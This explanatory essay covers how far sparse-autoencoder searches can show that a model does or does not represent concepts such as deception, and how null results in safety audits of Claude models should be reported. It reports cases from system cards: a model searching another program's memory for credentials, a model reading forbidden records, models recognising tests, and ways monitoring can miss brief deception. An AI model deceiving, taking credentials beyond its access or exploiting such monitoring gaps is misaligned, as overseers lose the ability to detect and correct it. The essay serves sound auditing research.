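With deception, the question is usually different too, since it is about whether the model lies. A model trained on a large part of the web almost certainly represents the concept of lying, so p is close to 1 before anyone searches. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned against reading much into this because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

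A safety auditor wants to know whether the model is being deceptive in particular conversations. Bayes' rule still applies, but r is now the probability that the relevant latents fire when the model is deceiving someone. Measuring r requires conversations in which the model is known to be deceiving someone.

### What a matching latent shows

A successful search is also less conclusive than it looks. The probability that the model represents the concept after a match is

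pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, this is 0.92 if f is 0.05 and 0.75 if f is 0.2. The false-match rate tends to rise with the number of latents you check, because each additional latent is another chance for a lucky match.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits false matches with a method called knockoffs, which pairs each latent with an artificial decoy. The decoy has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the labels. A classifier receives both, and a latent passes only if its weight exceeds its decoy's by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar set the margin so that no more than about 10% of the passing latents should be false matches. In a test on positive and negative film reviews, 129 of the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M passed.

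The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations. A latent can also fail because it largely duplicates one that passed, or because its effect is too weak to detect in about 4,000 sentences. Likewise, a concept can be present even if no latent is found for it.

Even a genuine match doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They looked for the latents that most increased the probability of "sad" relative to "happy" as the next word. The top two were a latent for people who need time alone and a latent for sadness. The most *active* latents, apart from those that fire at the start of any text, included one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". These explain the model's answer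 less well.

The label can also be a poor guide to what a latent does. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a session in which the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change and searched for them in another program's memory. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired during the search. Strengthening this latent reduced the searching, although its label might suggest the opposite, and the model more often stopped and refused, saying that the task was unsafe. Weakening the latent also reduced the searching, but the model then carried on with the task by ordinary means.

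Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. The label describes the text on which the latent fires, but nobody could have predicted from the label alone what strengthening the latent would do.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. (Three of them also wrote the theory of atomic features discussed earlier.) They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't name it in advance as the answer to a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may not know beforehand that surprise predicts which headlines people click on.

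They base their case on where SAEs have done badly and where they have done well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The study covered 113 tasks and included tests with little data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, and four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at getting a model to talk about a chosen subject. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

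In all of these tasks, the researcher starts with a concept and has other ways to look for it. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. So after a search for hafnium finds nothing, a classifier trained on the raw activations is a better test than another SAE.

In the successful cases, researchers used the SAE to discover the concept. Movva and colleagues wanted to find what makes a headline popular. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting. Lindsey and colleagues examined how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. They found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line,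 which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line, and they confirmed this with interventions.

You can also check a discovery without the SAE. If a latent leads you to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, you can label the headlines yourself and test the claim, so it matters less if the latent misses some of the protest headlines. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), on the use of such methods in economics, adds as a safeguard statistical tests designed for the large number of hypotheses that an SAE generates.

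These safeguards catch false discoveries, but they can't reveal concepts that are missing from the dictionary. The economics paper notes that its hypotheses come from the SAE's original training on an outside body of text. A concept that was too rare in that text to get a latent can't become a hypothesis, however important it is in the new data. This matters little if you want a few good ideas about headlines, but much more if you want to find undesirable behaviour in language models, as Peng and colleagues recommend, because an auditor also wants to know whether the list of behaviours is complete.

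Some researchers also object that the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues reply that many questions in auditing, social science and medicine do not. Others object that the division is too sharp. Peng and colleagues partly agree, citing newer work in which SAEs steer models well once researchers choose the right latents.

The evidence for the two halves of their position is also uneven. The negative results come from large comparisons with simple baselines. The couplet is a single worked example, for which Lindsey and colleagues used close relatives of SAEs rather than SAEs themselves. The division helps in deciding which tool to try first, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are good at finding *all* the unknown concepts of a given kind.

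### Checks after a failed search

#### Positive controls

The known concepts recommended earlier for comparing widths can also serve as positive controls for a failed search. If the search was for hafnium, the controls could be equally rare elements that a linear probe detects at the same layer. The share of these controls that the same search finds is an estimate of r.

The precision of the recall estimate depends on the number of controls. If you find 12 out of 20, recall could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Starting from an even prior, a failed search for hafnium would then leave a probability between 0.16 and 0.39. If you find all 20, you can be 95% confident that recall is above 86%, which lowers the probability to at most 0.12. To be equally confident that recall is above 95%, you would need to test 59 controls and find them all.

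Controls for a behaviour are harder to obtain, but researchers can train a model to show the behaviour. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study by one author, uses a model that Anthropic trained to be deceptive. The study compares responses in which the model conceals something with responses in which it confesses, and finds 43 latents whose activity differs even after a strict correction for testing many latents. The difference appears when the study measures only the assistant's responses, but disappears when it pools whole conversations.

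A search can miss suitable latents in the dictionary because of how it combines tokens. Suppose a latent's activation is higher by 2 on the 50 tokens of a deceptive answer, in a conversation of 1,000 tokens. The difference is 2 when averaged over the answer but only 0.1 when averaged over the conversation, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

Controls can mislead because the target may differ from them in a way you haven't thought of. For example, a model trained to conceal something may represent concealment more clearly than a model that learned to conceal by accident, so recall measured on the first model could overestimate recall on the second.

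#### Linear probes and differences of means

If you have labelled examples, you can skip the dictionary and look for the concept directly in the activations. You can train a linear probe, or average the activations separately for examples with and without the concept and subtract one average from the other.

Both methods need a test on new examples. An activation vector in a mid-sized model has several thousand numbers, which is usually enough for a linear classifier to separate 1,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Success on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the method has found the concept.

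The new examples should also differ in style from the old ones. Anthropic built a direction for "evaluation awareness" (the model recognizing a situation as a test) by taking the difference between average activations on two groups of prompts. Both groups described the same situation, but only one said outright that it was a test. Such a direction might detect the wording of the prompts rather than the model's own suspicion. Anthropic found it somewhat noisy. Its results also agreed only weakly with those of an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, whose descriptions can include false details.

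Anthropic also looked for false alarms in about 2,700 turns from its staff's real coding sessions, where the model had no reason to suspect a test. The verbalizer's descriptions indicated unspoken evaluation awareness in seven of them, or about 0.3%. This negative control gives a rough value for f. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

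A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may never use it, because the probe would work just as well if later layers didn't use that direction. A failed probe is also inconclusive. The model might represent the concept at another layer, on another token, or as a curve that no single direction captures, or the probe might have had too few examples to train it. You can measure the probe's recall on the same positive controls.

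#### Probes on groups of latents

If a probe works on the activations, the next step is to train another probe that can use many latents at once. If it succeeds where every single latent failed, the dictionary contains the information but spreads it over several latents.

A group chosen in this way may be incomplete. Baker's method for image models tests the group with a second probe, which reads the raw activations and can detect the concept through latents outside the group. The method suppresses the chosen latents more and more strongly until the second probe detects the concept in at most 5% of the image regions where it did before. If the probe still detects the concept in more than 5% of those regions at the strongest setting, much of the concept probably lies outside the group. Baker also checks the finished images, because later parts of the model can restore a concept removed at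 one layer.

A probe on thousands of latents can also succeed too easily, because it can combine latents that individually have little to do with the concept. Its success shows that the information survived the encoder, but doesn't give you a latent to monitor.

#### Tests on the reconstruction error

You can also train a probe on the reconstruction error, x − x̂. If hafnium is easy to detect in the error but not in the latents, the SAE has dropped it, and a wider or more specialised dictionary might recover it.

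If the probe succeeds on both, the result is harder to interpret. An SAE that represents hafnium too weakly leaves some of the hafnium direction in the error, so finding it there doesn't mean the dictionary lacks a hafnium latent. The probe might also detect hafnium in the error indirectly, if the SAE reconstructs technical chemistry badly in general.

#### Causal interventions

To find out whether the model uses a concept, change its representation and see whether the output changes. With SAE latents, the most direct way is to set one latent to zero on one token and run the rest of the model again. This takes one run per latent, so Templeton and colleagues often narrowed the list first with a quick estimate, called attribution:

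fᵢ(x) · (g · dᵢ)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation affects the difference between the scores of two possible next words. The estimate is large when latent i is strongly active and its direction dᵢ favours one of the words. In their examples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of setting latents to zero. For a concept without a latent, you can make the same estimate with the direction that a probe found.

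An intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept, because later layers may still read it from another direction. An intervention that does change the output needs to be compared with interventions on unrelated directions, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. For example, when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, it also tried directions with no relevant meaning, made from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

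Results may also not hold after further training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

### Null results in safety audits

Developers have begun to use SAEs to look for signs of dangerous behaviour before they release a model. They describe the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic listed SAE latents among the tools it had tried in assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of a system card will find it reassuring that no worrying latents were found, so developers need to word that result carefully.

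#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. One part compared the finished model with an earlier version:

1. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through post-training, and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions.
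2. It ran the early and final versions on several sets of text, including scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave.
3. For each latent, it averaged the activity over all tokens and ranked latents by how much this average had risen.

Activation of latents for fake or fictional content rose strongly in the scenarios designed to test for misbehaviour. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had become more likely to represent those scenarios as artificial. It also reported in the card that the analysis "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features", but cautioned that the experiments are "far from airtight" and that the absence of evidence doesn't conclusively rule deception out.

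The caveat is right but could have been more specific, because the method could miss deception in several ways. A deception latent that was equally active in both versions would not appear in a ranking of changes. One that fires on a few tokens of a long transcript would have a low average activation. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured only the prompts, so it could not have detected a latent that fires only while the model is acting deceptively. The stable reconstruction error is also weak evidence that nothing was missed, since an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing rare concepts.

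The analysis did have something like a positive control. The model had become more likely to say that it was being tested, and activity also rose in the latents for fake content, so the method can detect at least one change that is also visible in behaviour. But this was a large change on many tokens, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect brief or subtle deception. The card's account of the comparison gives no recall for such deception.

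By Bayes' rule, the null result supports the claim that latents for deception were not among those that rose most, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't deceive strategically. Another experiment in the card gives more direct evidence. When Anthropic suppressed the model's evaluation awareness, the most common failure was going along with harmful requests or leading scenarios, rather than pursuing hidden goals.

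#### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos card describes a search better suited to rare events. Anthropic started with a list of concepts that included deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without really doing the task). It found latents for them by comparing matched pairs of texts with and without each concept, so the search didn't depend only on labels. It then took each latent's highest activity in a training transcript instead of the average, and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A brief signal can therefore trigger a flag. Without a recall figure, though, we can't tell how many deceptive transcripts stayed below the threshold.

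One of the card's case studies draws a stronger conclusion from inactive latents. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. According to the card, "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the search, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

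This inference has more support than the one about Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the dictionary had latents for cheating and for having privileged information, and they fired strongly in the same transcript once the answer appeared. But the model might represent a plan to peek at an answer with different latents from the ones that fire after it has seen the answer. Suppose the monitored latents fire in 60% of deliberate cases and 5% of accidents, and both explanations are equally likely beforehand. If the latents didn't fire, there would still be about a 30% chance that the search was deliberate. With a rate of 90% in deliberate cases, that chance would fall to about 10%. Without an estimate of how often the latents fire in deliberate cases, "consistent with an accident" would be a better description than "genuinely accidental".

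The card's wording is more careful for the session where the model looked for credentials. It says that neither SAE latents nor the verbalizer "provide clear evidence" that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, though both indicated some awareness that the actions might be unsafe. This wording reports a lack of clear evidence without claiming that the model didn't know.

The card follows a similar practice for evaluation awareness. Based on the verbalizer and what the model wrote, it classes 7.6% of turns in its automated tests as aware, 9.4% as ambiguous and 83.0% as showing no signs of awareness. The separate ambiguous group avoids counting every unclear result as a negative. The model may still have been aware in some of the 83.0%, since the verbalizer can miss awareness and nobody knows how often it does.

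### How to report a null result

A useful report says what the search covered and how often the same search succeeds on comparable concepts. For hafnium, with invented numbers, it could read:

> We searched the 900,000 alive latents of an SAE at layer 17 and found none for hafnium. The same search found latents for 8 of 20 equally rare elements that linear probes detect at that layer, so not finding one for hafnium is only weak evidence that the model does not represent it there.

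If the search had found all 59 such elements, the last clause could read "strong evidence". If there were no controls, it should state that the result doesn't show whether the model represents hafnium. If a probe for hafnium itself succeeds, the report should lead with that, because it largely settles whether the model represents hafnium, and the null result is then about the dictionary.

For a safety audit, the controls should be transcripts in which the behaviour is known to occur:

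> Latents that fired in 27 of 30 transcripts of deliberate concealment, and in 2 of 100 ordinary transcripts, did not fire in this transcript.
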